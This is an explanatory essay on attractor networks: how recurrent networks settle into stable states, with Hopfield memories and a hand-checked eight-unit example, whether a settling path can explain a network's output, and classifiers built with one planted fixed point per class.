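# Attractor dynamics as explanation: can a recurrent network's path to a stable state be the reason for its output?

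## What is an attractor network, and how does it settle?

An attractor network is a recurrent neural network that repeatedly updates a list of numbers by a fixed rule and gives its output once the numbers stop changing. In a recurrent network, activity feeds back into the network, whereas a feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers only once. The stable states in which an attractor network can settle are called its attractors. There are often several, and the output then depends on which one the network reaches.

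The idea became widely used as a theory of memory. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network that restores a stored pattern from a damaged or partial copy by settling. Neuroscientists have used the same principle to model circuits that hold a memory, control movement or weigh evidence. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) reviews the recordings that support it.

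A settling network passes through a series of intermediate states on its way to the answer. Anyone with access to the network can record, plot and analyse these states, and some researchers have offered the record as an explanation of why the network gave one output rather than another. Whether the record does explain the output depends a good deal on how the particular network settles, so this section starts with the mechanics.

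Settling drew new interest in 2025 and 2026, when researchers published language models and puzzle solvers that repeatedly apply the same block of layers to their own internal state before they answer. Such a looped model is a kind of recurrent network, so one can ask whether its state settles, and where. Work on the older memory models has also continued. *A Dynamical Theory of Sequential Retrieval in Input-Driven Hopfield Networks* (2026) combines a fast Hopfield-type memory with a slow layer that accumulates evidence from outside.

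### States, fixed points and stability

The *state* of a network is the list of numbers that it carries from one update to the next. With N units there are N numbers, so a state is a point in an N-dimensional space. The *update rule*, written F, turns each state into the next:

x(k+1) = F(x(k))

The rule generates x(1), x(2) and so on from a starting state x(0). The whole sequence, including x(0), is the *settling trajectory*, or "the path" for short. Some models use continuous time and replace the step-by-step rule with a differential equation, dx/dt = G(x), which makes the path a smooth curve.

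A *fixed point* is a state that the rule leaves unchanged: F(x\*) = x\*, or in continuous time G(x\*) = 0. A fixed point can be unstable, like a pencil balanced on its tip, which falls at the slightest disturbance. Khona and Fiete define an *attractor* as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow, and a stable fixed point is the simplest case. An attractor can also be a cycle that the network repeats forever, or a chaotic set on which it wanders without repeating itself. Neither gives a final state from which to read an answer, so "attractor" here usually means a stable fixed point.

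To test whether a fixed point is stable, one disturbs the state by a small amount δ and tracks how the disturbance changes. After one update it is approximately Jδ, where J, the *Jacobian*, is the matrix of derivatives of the update rule at the fixed point, with one entry for the effect of each unit on each other unit. With a single unit, J is just a number μ, and the lecture notes *Module 2* give the disturbance after k updates as μᵏ times its original size. After ten updates, the disturbance has shrunk to 0.6 percent of its original size if μ = 0.6, or grown to 2.6 times that size if μ = 1.1.

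With many units, the eigenvalues of J play the role of μ. They are the factors by which J stretches or shrinks a disturbance along certain directions, and if they are complex, the disturbance spirals. For step-by-step updates, the fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has modulus (absolute size) below 1, and unstable if any has modulus above 1. In continuous time, a disturbance grows or decays as e^(λt), so stability requires every eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian of G to have a negative real part. The two tests are easy to confuse, but an eigenvalue of −3 means fast decay in continuous time and rapidly growing oscillation in discrete updates.

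A network of one unit can illustrate all this. Suppose its rule is a(k+1) = tanh(2a(k)), where tanh is a smooth function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. This rule has three fixed points, at 0 and at about +0.96 and −0.96. The derivative at 0 is 2, so 0 is unstable. At the other two it is about 0.17, so both are strongly stable. Starting from 0.1, the unit takes the values 0.10, 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96. Starting from −0.1, it takes the same values with a minus sign.

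All positive starting states end at +0.96. They form its *basin of attraction*, the set of starting states that end at a given attractor. The negative starting states form the other basin, and the unstable point 0 is the *basin boundary* between them. In a space of many dimensions, the boundary, also called the separatrix, is a surface. It often contains saddle points, which are fixed points that attract along some directions and repel along others. A path can run close to a saddle before it turns towards an attractor. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) describes a trained network with eight possible outputs and one stable fixed point for each. Among these points are saddles with one, two or three unstable directions, which route the activity to the correct stable point. The researchers mapped the routes by starting the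 network 100 times near each fixed point and recording where it went, which gave a graph of fixed points joined by transition probabilities.

The last piece is the *readout*, the rule that turns a state into an output. In the one-unit network, it could be the sign of a. In a memory network, the settled state may itself be the output. A classifier might output the class whose attractor is nearest, or pass the state through a linear layer. Because a readout discards most of the state, the output can stop changing before the state does, and two quite different resting states can produce the same output.

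A network can also use *slow points*, which are states that the update changes so little that they act like fixed points for the length of a task. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, for instance, a disturbance takes about 69 updates to halve, so most of it remains at the end of a 20-step task. Sussillo and Barak's *Opening the Black Box* (2012) made the search for fixed and slow points into a general method for analysing trained networks, and the journal version (2013) applies it to three networks, including one that stores three bits. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) starts the search from many states that the network visits in ordinary use and minimises q = (1/N)‖h − F(h, 0)‖², the average squared change that one update without input makes to the state h. Where fixed or slow points form a continuous line, the network has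 a *line attractor*. Disturbances across the line die out but those along it persist, so the network can store a running total as a position on the line. Khona and Fiete point out that the basic linear design needs fine tuning, because feedback must cancel decay exactly along one direction.

### Two ways for an input to enter

The network described so far has no input. There are two standard places to add one, and an explanation that fits one design can be irrelevant to the other.

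In the first design, the input is the starting state. x(0) is set to an image, a damaged pattern or any other input, and the rule then runs without using the input again. The attractors exist before the input arrives and are the same for every input. The input only sets the starting position, which lies in one basin or another. Different starts can lead to different attractors, so the natural thing to explain is why this start belongs to this basin.

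In the second design, *input injection*, the network receives the input again at every update: x(k+1) = F(x(k), u), where u is the encoded input. The starting state can therefore be the same for every input. *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mozer, Kazakov and Lindsey, 2018) uses this design to clean up noisy internal representations. Its update rule is a(k) = f(Wa(k−1) + c), where W holds the weights, f is a squashing function such as tanh and c is computed from the input. The state starts at zero, and a further layer reads the output from the settled state. In tests on learned patterns, with a tolerance of 0.01 on further change, the network typically converged in under five steps and nearly always in under ten.

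In the one-unit network a(k+1) = tanh(0.5a(k) + c), where c is a constant input, the slope of the update rule never exceeds 0.5. Each update therefore at least halves the distance between any two states, so every starting state leads to the same final state. That state is about 0.90 for c = 1 and about −0.90 for c = −1. Each input has only one attractor, so there are no competing basins. The input explains the final state by fixing where the attractor lies, while the starting state explains nothing about it because any other start would have led there too.

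Feeding in the input does not guarantee this, however. If the weight is raised from 0.5 to 2 and c is set to 0.3, the rule has two stable states, at about 0.98 and −0.91. The input moves the basin boundary from 0 to −0.31, but both attractors remain. One of them vanishes only when c exceeds about 0.53 in size. Below that, the input and the starting state together determine the outcome. The mathematician Hirsch argued that, since a constant input need not determine the equilibrium, the starting state has to be reset whenever the input changes. *Neural network models* (2023) accepts the premise but rejects the reset. A network that keeps its old state can end at different attractors after different sequences of inputs, and can therefore record their order. Either way, explaining the output of a network with an injected input requires first establishing whether that input leaves one attractor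 or several.

### The Hopfield network

Hopfield's 1982 network is the standard example of the first design, and its settling is the easiest to follow in full. Each unit has two possible values. Hopfield mostly used 0 and 1, but he also gave the version with +1 and −1, which makes the arithmetic shorter.

Suppose the network is to store P patterns, each a list of N signs. Write ξᵢ for the sign of unit i in a given pattern. The weight between units i and j is

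wᵢⱼ = (1/N) × (sum over the patterns of ξᵢξⱼ), with wᵢᵢ = 0

For each pattern, the weight between two units increases by 1/N if they have the same sign and decreases by 1/N if they have opposite signs. This is a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections strengthen between cells that are active together. One pass over the patterns gives all the weights.

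To run the network, pick one unit at random and compute its *field*, the weighted sum of the other units' present values:

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ

Units update one at a time. A unit becomes +1 if its field is positive and −1 if its field is negative, and it keeps its value if the field is exactly zero. The network has settled when every unit's sign agrees with its field. This check does not need a Jacobian, and none exists, because a threshold has no useful derivative.

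Why must the process stop? Hopfield answered with a quantity that physicists would recognise as the energy of a magnet:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j

Each pair of units contributes −wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ. The contribution is negative when the two signs fit the weight between them, and positive when they clash. Now let unit i change by Δsᵢ while all others stay as they are. The terms that contain sᵢ add up to −sᵢhᵢ, so the energy changes by

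ΔE = −Δsᵢ × hᵢ

The rule lets a unit change only towards the sign of its field, so Δsᵢ and hᵢ have the same sign and every flip lowers the energy (ΔE < 0). The network can never return to a state it has left, because the energy would have to rise. Since N units have only 2ᴺ possible states, the network stops changing after finitely many flips, when it reaches a state in which no single flip would lower the energy.

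The argument depends on symmetric weights, no self-connections, and updating one unit at a time. Symmetry (wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ) is needed when adding up the terms containing sᵢ. The energy contains the average of the two weights between a pair, while the field on unit i contains only the weight from j to i, so the two match only if the weights are equal. The ban on self-connections keeps a unit's own old value out of its field. A lone unit with a weight of −1 to itself would reverse its sign at every update and never settle. A positive self-connection does less harm because it holds a unit where it is. Updating one unit at a time ensures that the field is still correct when the unit changes. If two units with a mutual weight of +1 start at (+, −) and update together, each copies the other's old value, and the pair alternates forever between (−, +) and (+, −). Mozer and colleagues, whose units all update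 at once, cite a theorem by Koiran that under symmetric weights and mild further conditions such a network ends either at a fixed point or in a cycle of length two. Their test for convergence therefore compares each output with the one two steps earlier.

A network with asymmetric weights is not guaranteed to reach a stable state, though it may still do so. Hopfield ran 30-unit networks with random asymmetric weights and found that most runs ended in a stable state, while some ended in a simple cycle and others wandered chaotically within a small region. Fifty runs with one particular set of weights all ended in one of two or three ways. Khona and Fiete describe cycles and chaos as the generic outcome in large networks with strong asymmetric weights. Most networks that engineers train have asymmetric weights, so the energy argument does not automatically apply to them.

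Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties like those of two-state neurons*, extended the argument to continuous time and continuously varying units, and included a constant external input to each unit. The input adds a term to the energy, which tilts the landscape the state descends, but the network still comes to rest. The state moves downhill, as in the usual picture of a ball rolling into the nearest valley, but not necessarily by the steepest path, because, as Hopfield noted for a network of two units, it does not in general cross the energy contours at right angles.

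In *Input-Driven Dynamics for Robust Memory Retrieval in Hopfield Networks*, Betteti, Bullo and colleagues (2024) argue that an input that tilts the landscape can also spoil the memories. If the added input is a mixture of several stored patterns, the lowest points of the tilted landscape may correspond to none of them. They also object to the first design, because the classic account doesn't describe how an external signal becomes a starting state. Their own model is an example of the second design, in which the input decides which attractors exist. The input acts on the weights, multiplying each pattern's share by the match α between that pattern and the input. A pattern can be a resting state only if its α exceeds 1, and if several patterns exceed 1, each is stable only above a second, higher threshold. If no pattern exceeds 1, the network falls to the zero state, which they call the confusion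 state. If exactly one does, the network ends at that pattern or its mirror image from almost every start.

The original network also has unwanted stable states. A *spurious attractor* is a stable state that corresponds to no stored memory (or, in other kinds of network, to no intended class or correct answer). Some are unavoidable, because reversing every sign in a state leaves all the products sᵢsⱼ, and hence the energy, unchanged. The mirror image of each stored pattern is therefore exactly as stable as the pattern itself. Others are blends of several patterns. When Hopfield stored five random patterns in 30 units and started from random states, about 85 percent of runs ended in an assigned memory, 10 percent in a stable state of no obvious meaning, and 5 percent very near a memory. He counted mirror images as memories, so the share of failures was larger by the definition above. The settling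 process doesn't distinguish spurious attractors from memories, since in both cases the energy falls until the units stop flipping.

A related effect limits how many patterns the network can store. When the network is in one stored pattern, the field on each unit is the sum of a signal that supports the correct sign and crosstalk from all the other patterns. For P random patterns and N units, the crosstalk behaves like noise with a typical size of about √((P−1)/N), against a signal of 1. With enough patterns, the crosstalk outweighs the signal on some units, which then flip, and the network starts to move away from the stored pattern. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, five patterns were almost always stable. With fifteen, about half drifted to a stable state with fewer than five errors and the rest ended somewhere quite different, so he put the limit at about 0.15N. Betteti and colleagues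 give 0.14N as the usual later estimate, and N/(6 log N) if recall must be exact. For a thousand units, that is 140 patterns if some error is acceptable and about 24 if none is. They also note that newer versions with higher-order interactions between units can store far more.

Basins of attraction shrink well before that limit, and they differ in size. In the 30-unit network, a starting state that differed from a memory in five or fewer units reached the nearest memory more than 90 percent of the time. The rate fell to 20 percent at a difference of twelve units. Runs from random starting states were twenty times as likely to end in some stored patterns and their mirror images as in others.

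### Eight units and two patterns

A network small enough to check by hand makes the link to explanation concrete. Let eight units store two patterns:

A = (+ + + + − − − −)

B = (+ − + − + − + −)

The rule above, with its factor of 1/8 and no self-connections, gives each pair of units a weight of 0.25 if they have equal signs in both patterns, −0.25 if they have opposite signs in both, and 0 if they have equal signs in one and opposite signs in the other. The network now starts from A with unit 1 flipped to −.

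| Unit | In A | In B | At the start | Weight to unit 1 | Contribution to the field on unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | − | none | none |
| 2 | + | − | + | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | + | + | + | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | + | − | + | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | − | + | − | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | − | − | − | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 | − | + | − | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | − | − | − | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The field on unit 1 is 0.75. The field is positive and the unit's state is negative, so the unit flips when it is next updated. The change Δs is 2, so the energy changes by −2 × 0.75 = −1.5.

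Counting pairs confirms the figure. Twelve pairs of units have a nonzero weight. At the start, nine of them fit their weights and three clash (unit 1 with units 3, 6 and 8), so the energy is −9 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 = −1.5. After unit 1 flips, all twelve fit and the energy is −3. Every other unit already agreed with its field at the start, so the order of updates makes no difference. Any units updated before unit 1 stay as they are, unit 1 flips on its turn, and the network then stays in A.

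Unit 1 became positive because unit 3 was positive and units 6 and 8 were negative, with each contributing 0.25. Units 2, 4, 5 and 7 had no influence. The three units influence unit 1 because, in both stored patterns A and B, unit 3 has the same sign as unit 1, and units 6 and 8 have the opposite sign. This explanation is about as simple as one can be for a settling step, and it is complete, exact and possible to check by hand.

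The network has exactly four stable states: A, B and their mirror images. A and B are orthogonal, meaning they match in exactly half their places, so no blend of them is stable. Capacity estimates suggest that eight units can hold barely one pattern, but those estimates are for random patterns in large networks. Of the 256 possible starting states, 25 lead to A whatever the order of updates, including all eight that differ from A in one unit. From many others, including some that differ from A in only two units, the final state depends on which unit changes first, which is best discussed with the effects of noise.

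Even in the easy case, the flip explains how the network repaired unit 1 but not why it settled in A rather than B, because unit 1 is positive in both stored patterns. A and B differ only on units 2, 4, 5 and 7, which started at their A values and never changed. They have zero weights to the other four units, so flipping unit 1 could not have affected them. Someone who watched only what changed would miss the part of the input that selected the memory.

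## What would make the path a reason for the output?

The record of the eight-unit network explained how unit 1 became positive, but not why the network settled in A rather than B. A path therefore answers some versions of the question "Why did the network give this output?" better than others. The person asking may want to know how the network produced the output, why it gave this output rather than another, or which parts of the input mattered.

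The path is best at explaining how the network reached its output. Philosophers who ask for a mechanism generally expect the steps between the input and the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a drug trial, which can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. The network's path supplies the intermediate steps, and the update rule shows how each one led to the next.

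Explaining why one output occurred rather than another is harder. Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, points out that a cause can explain an event relative to one alternative but not relative to another. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but it doesn't explain why India has a famine when other countries with the same drought have none. India's lack of food reserves might explain that. Lipton calls the alternative the *foil*, and argues that the answer must cite a cause that made the difference. A classifier with ten classes has nine foils for every output, and a path that runs close to the basin of one may stay far from the other eight. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, notes that people ask such questions when an event surprises them, and that the foil is what they had expected. The class they expected need not be the one whose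 basin the path came closest to.

A single path does not show which parts of the input mattered. Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODEs for classification purposes*, describe a classifier with one planned fixed point per class. They distinguish saliency maps from what they call dynamical interpretability. A saliency map highlights the pixels that contributed most to a prediction but may not show how the network used them. Dynamical interpretability studies paths, fixed points and basins without tracing every neuron's contribution. Finding out which pixels mattered requires changing some, running the network again and comparing the results.

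### Faithful and merely plausible accounts

The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. By that standard, every recorded path explains the output, even one that nobody could learn anything from. Researchers who study explanations of neural networks usually require more of an explanation than this.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish *plausible* explanations, which convince people, from *faithful* ones, which reflect how the model reached its prediction. People often confuse the two. The paper imagines a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. These highlights would help users make better decisions, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but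 they would have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness. They also warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified, even for models designed to be transparent.

The warning applies to attractor networks. A raw path can't be unfaithful, since it is the sequence of states, but hardly anyone reads a raw path. Pacifico and colleagues run one of their classifiers on small pictures of clothing with 784 numbers per state and 80 updates, so each path contains more than 62,000 numbers. People look instead at a two-dimensional plot or a verbal summary, and either can mislead. A two-dimensional plot may show a path touching a boundary that it never approached. Curves that converge on labelled points also look convincing whether or not the network has learned anything.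 In a two-class toy task, both of the class points that Pacifico and colleagues planted were stable before training, so paths that started close to them would have converged on them even without it. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers must test whether an explanation method responds to what the model has learned, rather than judge the method by its looks.

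Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a stricter definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network by the causal processes inside it. An explanation has *behavioural* faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory* faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate values also match the model's, layer by layer. If updates take the place of layers, a raw path has perfect explanatory faithfulness, but only because it is a copy. A copy is not enough for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who hold that a good explanation compresses what it explains in a way that helps people understand it. They also require explanations to be falsifiable. A case cited in their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), shows why this matters. Two research groups gave apparently valid explanations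 of the same model, but the mechanisms they proposed contradicted each other.

### Four tests

An account of a path should therefore make falsifiable claims. Four tests help distinguish a path that explains an output from one that merely comes before it.

1. *Intervention.* Changing the path partway changes the output when the account predicts a change, and leaves it alone when the account predicts none.
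2. *Rival.* The path shows how near the network came to a different answer.
3. *Added information.* The path tells an observer something that the input and the end state do not.
4. *Repetition.* The account still holds when someone runs the network again.

The intervention test follows the philosopher James Woodward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E, and that a good explanation shows how E would have differed if things had been different. Birth control pills don't explain why a man who takes them doesn't become pregnant, because he wouldn't become pregnant without them either. Hitchcock and Woodward also require that the intervention affect the outcome only through the variable under study. This is easy to arrange in a network by stopping the run, overwriting the state and letting the rule continue.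 Ayonrinde and Jaburi count such access among the particular advantages of studying neural networks, where a researcher can intervene at any point and repeat the experiment exactly.

Interventions can also expose quantities that an observer can read from a state but that the network doesn't use. One such quantity is the nearest class attractor partway through a run, which is tempting to treat as the network's provisional answer. Pacifico and colleagues turn it into a margin,

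m = (d_wrong − d_right) / (d_wrong + d_right)

where d_right is the distance from the state to the correct attractor and d_wrong the distance to the closest wrong one. The margin runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the correct attractor is nearer. In their toy task, some paths started nearer the correct attractor, moved nearer to the wrong one and then came back.

This margin measures distance to the attractors, but the rival test needs distance to the basin boundary. A state can be nearer to one attractor yet settle at the other. In the one-unit network whose injected input left two attractors, at 0.98 and −0.91, the boundary lay at −0.31. A state of −0.1 is nearer to −0.91, so its margin is about −0.14 if 0.98 is the correct answer, but it settles at 0.98. One can measure how close the rival was by pushing the state by different amounts, rerunning the network each time, and finding the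 smallest push that changes the outcome. In a large network, this is practical only along a few chosen directions.

The added-information test should measure what the path adds for someone who sees only the input and the state in which the network settled. Someone who knows the starting state and the rule of a deterministic network can already compute the whole path, so they would learn nothing strictly new from seeing it.

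A deterministic network that starts from exactly the same state follows the same path, so it passes the repetition test trivially. The test matters when units update in random order, when noise disturbs the state, or when the input differs slightly. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a common assumption behind the test, that similar inputs with similar outputs should receive similar explanations. From some starting states of the eight-unit network, the outcome depends on the order of updates, so an account of one run may be false of the next.

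The results of these tests can be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies and will therefore fail on some inputs, so it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or group of inputs. For example, an account of a network's path might hold deep inside a basin but fail near its edge.

### One equation with two answers

The simplest system on which to try the tests is

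dx/dt = x − x³

The state is a single number, and it stops changing where x − x³ = 0, which happens at −1, 0 and +1. The derivative of the right-hand side is 1 − 3x². It equals 1 at zero, so small disturbances grow there, and −2 at both other points, so they shrink. The system therefore has two attractors, +1 and −1, with the boundary between their basins at 0. The equation has an exact solution,

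x(t) = x(0)eᵗ / √(1 + x(0)²(e²ᵗ − 1))

which gives the following paths for two nearby starting states.

| Time | Start at 0.1 | Start at 0.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.264 | 0.485 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.596 | 0.833 | 0.237 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.972 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.002 |

Both states reach +1, but they first move apart. The gap between them peaks at about 0.27 near t = 1.6, falls to about 0.24 at t = 2 and then vanishes. This happens because the derivative is positive while x is below about 0.58, which drives neighbouring states apart, and negative above that, which draws them together.

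Suppose the state starts at 0.1 and reaches 0.4 after about 1.5 units of time. If someone then pushes it to −0.1, it settles at −1 and the output reverses. If they push it to +0.1 instead, it still settles at +1, but about 1.5 units later. The push to −0.1 lowers the state by 0.5. The same reduction at t = 3 doesn't reverse the output, because it moves the state only from about 0.9 to 0.4. At any moment, a downward push reverses the output only if it is larger than x. The account predicts all of these results correctly, so it passes the intervention test.

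A cruder account, which ignores x³ because it is tiny near zero, would pass only in part. It says that the state grows by a factor of about 2.72 per unit of time. From 0.1, it predicts 0.272 at t = 1, close to the true 0.264, but at t = 3 it predicts 2.0 when the state is at 0.9. Woodward uses the term "invariance" for the range of interventions over which a generalisation continues to hold. He compares this with Hooke's law, which describes a spring correctly until someone stretches it too far.

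The path also shows how close the rival outcome was, since the distance to the boundary is x. But that distance was smallest at the start and only grew, so an observer who knew the starting state and the position of the boundary could have found the closest approach without the path. With many dimensions, the closest approach may come much later, because a path can start well away from the boundary and still pass near a saddle. Repeated runs of the equation give the same result unless one adds noise.

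### Does the start already fix the outcome?

A more general objection is that in a deterministic network that receives no input after the start, the starting state and the rule fix every later state. A path also cannot cross from one basin into another. This follows from the definition of a basin, because if a later state on the path led to a different attractor, the starting state would lead there too, since its path runs through that later state. Pacifico and colleagues instead attribute it to the stability of the fixed points. So even if a plot shows the nearest attractor changing at step 20, the outcome was already settled at step 0.

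The philosopher Michael Strevens's account of explanation strengthens the objection. On his account, an explanation leaves out every detail that the result doesn't depend on. An explanation of why a stone broke a window, for example, leaves out details that affect only how the glass shattered. In the two-attractor system, an explanation of why the state ended at +1 therefore includes only the rule and the fact that x(0) was positive, and leaves out the rest of the path.

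Lipton's account of contrasts leads to the same conclusion. He argues that asking why one thing happened rather than another often means asking how the past would have differed if the first had not happened, with the laws of nature held constant. In a network, the update rule corresponds to the laws. If the rule stays the same, a path that ended at −1 would have to start differently from this one.

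Sometimes an explanation doesn't need even the starting state. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the example of coffee that is at room temperature because it has been standing in the room for hours. We can explain its temperature without knowing its original temperature or its cooling curve. Philosophers call this an equilibrium explanation, and some, including Sober (1983) in *Equilibrium explanation*, regard such explanations as non-causal. Similarly, when a network's input leaves only one attractor, we can explain its output without knowing where the network started or what path it took.

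The start does fix the outcome, as the objection says, but this doesn't show that the path explains nothing. The state at t = 2 also fixes the outcome, and anyone who knows that state can predict the outcome without knowing the start, because the rule uses only the present state. The start is special only because it comes first, and it was itself the result of an image and perhaps an encoder. A state can also be a cause even if earlier states fixed it. By Woodward's criterion, the state of 0.4 helped cause the outcome because changing it to −0.1 would have reversed the outcome.

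Lipton might resist this reply. He rejects Lewis's view that we should imagine a different present with the same past, because in a deterministic world this would mean breaking the laws of nature. But overwriting a network's state breaks no laws, since the change comes from outside the network. Hitchcock and Woodward likewise base their counterfactuals on interventions rather than on what Lewis called miracles.

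The disagreement is therefore largely about which question is being asked. The best short answer to why this input gave +1 rather than −1 is the side of the boundary on which the network started. The path shows how the network got from there to its output, and when and how strongly one would have to intervene to change the result.

### What settling erases

Another objection is that settling erases the differences between inputs that reach the same attractor. If a classifier has ten classes and exactly one attractor for each, it can settle into only ten states, so the final state carries at most about 3.3 bits of information, however many pixels the image had. No analysis of that state alone could recover which pixels affected the output.

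In continuous time, the differences never disappear completely. Pacifico and colleagues note that paths of a differential equation of this kind cannot cross, so different starts lead to different states at any finite time. In principle, one could recover the input by running the equation backwards, but the differences soon become too small for this to work in practice. In the example, the gap between the two paths falls below the spacing of double-precision numbers near 1 by about t = 20.

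This is a problem for saliency methods that use derivatives to measure how much a small change in the input would alter the state. When x(0) = 0.1, a tiny change in x(0) grows to about 3.9 times its original size by t = 2, then shrinks to 4.5 percent of that size by t = 5 and about two millionths by t = 10. The derivative at the settled state would suggest that the starting value hardly mattered, although its sign determined the answer.

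The path keeps some information about the input that the end state loses. The state that starts at 0.2 reaches 0.9 after about 2.3 units of time, and the one that starts at 0.1 takes about 3.0. The paths therefore show which input started closer to the boundary, which can't be determined from the end state alone. This is a modest success on the added-information test, but the path still doesn't identify the pixels that placed the input there, because many different images can start at the same distance from a boundary. Finding those pixels requires varying the image and seeing which changes move the starting state across the boundary.

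Input injection also reduces the loss. In the one-unit network with a constant input c, the resting state moved as c changed, so the end state of such a network can still carry information about the input that produced it.

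## Can a classifier be built so that each class is a stable state?

In Hopfield's network, the designer chooses the attractors and the Hebbian rule then determines the basins. This works well for a memory, where the right answer is usually the stored pattern most similar to the input, but less well for a classifier, because two pictures of coats can differ in more pixels than a picture of a coat and one of a pullover. A classifier needs basins whose shapes are learned from examples. A group of physicists, mostly at the University of Florence, has built a series of such networks. They fix one point per class before training, use the image as the starting state, and train the rest of the network so that images of each class flow to that class's point.

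The dynamics of such a network seem to explain its output. It labelled a picture a coat because the picture lay in the coat basin and the state flowed to the coat attractor. This explanation is true only if the coat point is a stable fixed point and the state reaches it. The construction can guarantee that the point is fixed, and training usually makes it stable, but the network can label a picture correctly without its state ever reaching the point.

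### From double wells to planted points

Marino, Buffoni and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Attractors for Neural networks classification via Ordinary Differential Equations (SA-nODE)*, gave each pixel of the image its own unit. On its own, a unit comes to rest at either +0.5 or −0.5, the bottoms of two wells, so N unconnected units have 2ᴺ resting states. Connecting the units removes most of these. The state then moves according to

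dx/dt = −∇V(x) + βAx

where V describes the wells, A is the matrix of connections and β = 1/√N. To keep ten chosen patterns, one per class, the researchers write each as a list of values ±0.5 and build A so that it maps every one of them to zero. At such a pattern, no unit receives a push from the others, and every unit is already at the bottom of a well, so the state stays where it is. The group calls this "planting" a fixed point.

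Marino and colleagues could also guarantee stability. Near a planted pattern, a disturbance along an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ changes at the rate βλ − 8a²γ, where a = 0.5 is the position of the wells and γ sets their steepness. The disturbance shrinks when λ is below 8a²γ/β. For images of 784 pixels and the initial γ of 0.4, this limit is 22.4, and the trainable eigenvalues start around −5. All ten class points were therefore attractors before the network received any images, and the researchers kept the trainable eigenvalues below the limit throughout training. Training changed only γ and the remaining eigenvectors and eigenvalues.

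They also used a strict test, counting an image as correct only if at least 95 percent of the units ended with the same sign as in the class pattern. The network correctly classified 98.06 percent of test images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 88.21 percent of small clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST). Every sign matched for 9,776 of the 10,000 digits. One of the failures ended in a mixture of the patterns for 3 and 7, which Marino and colleagues interpret as uncertainty. It could equally be a spurious attractor like the blends in Hopfield's network, since guaranteeing that the ten planted points are stable doesn't rule out other stable points.

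Chicchi, Fanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers*, replaced the wells with the continuous version of Hopfield's model. Each unit decays towards zero and receives the activity of the others through the function f(x) = x²/(c + x²), which is flat near zero and levels off for large x. To plant a class pattern, the researchers required that applying f to each of its units give an eigenvector of the connection matrix. The condition for rest is then the same cubic equation for every unit, with three solutions: zero, a small positive value and a larger one. Any pattern made of these values can be a fixed point, and the researchers used zero and the larger value.

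This design no longer guaranteed stability, so Chicchi and colleagues checked for it after training by computing the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, and found that all had negative real parts. The version trained without noise reached 97.2 percent accuracy on MNIST. The label was the class whose pattern had the largest inner product with the final state. They acknowledge that this readout can accept a state that is still moving, or one resting in a spurious attractor that resembles the right pattern. In their runs, however, the state either clearly converged to the correct attractor or ended somewhere completely different, so a stricter readout based on distance gave about the same accuracy.

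*Train Stochastic Non Linear Coupled ODEs to Classify and Generate* (Gagliani, Pacifico and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to a broad family of equations and reached 98.58 percent on MNIST without noise. It gave each class its own block of units, which is active in that class's pattern and zero in all the others. This convenient choice also creates unintended fixed points, because any combination of the blocks' fixed points is itself a fixed point. Each block can take any of three values, so C classes produce 3ᶜ fixed points, or 59,049 for ten classes, of which only ten represent a digit. One of the others is the state in which every unit is zero. It is stable regardless of training, because the activation function is flat there and leaves only the decay. Gagliani and colleagues note that what matters for a classifier is keeping unwanted basins from interfering with the intended ones.

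### The construction of 2026

All these models use equations of a fixed form, and nothing guarantees that such equations can produce the motion that a given task needs. A *neural ODE* avoids the problem by using a small neural network to compute the velocity of the state. Neural ODEs usually have no planted attractors and need a separate readout layer, however. Pacifico and colleagues combined the two approaches in the classifier whose margin appeared in the last section. Its velocity field is

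dx/dt = −x + A₁f(A₂x + b₂) + b₁

The matrix A₂ passes the state to a layer of hidden units with activation function f, and A₁ passes their activity back. The vectors b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets, and the leak term −x pulls every unit towards zero.

A class point x̄ is a fixed point if the velocity there is zero, which means

A₁f(A₂x̄ + b₂) = x̄ − b₁

Write s for the hidden activity at the class point and y for x̄ − b₁. The condition is then A₁s = y. There is one such equation for each class, and placing the vectors side by side as columns gives a single matrix equation:

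A₁S = Y

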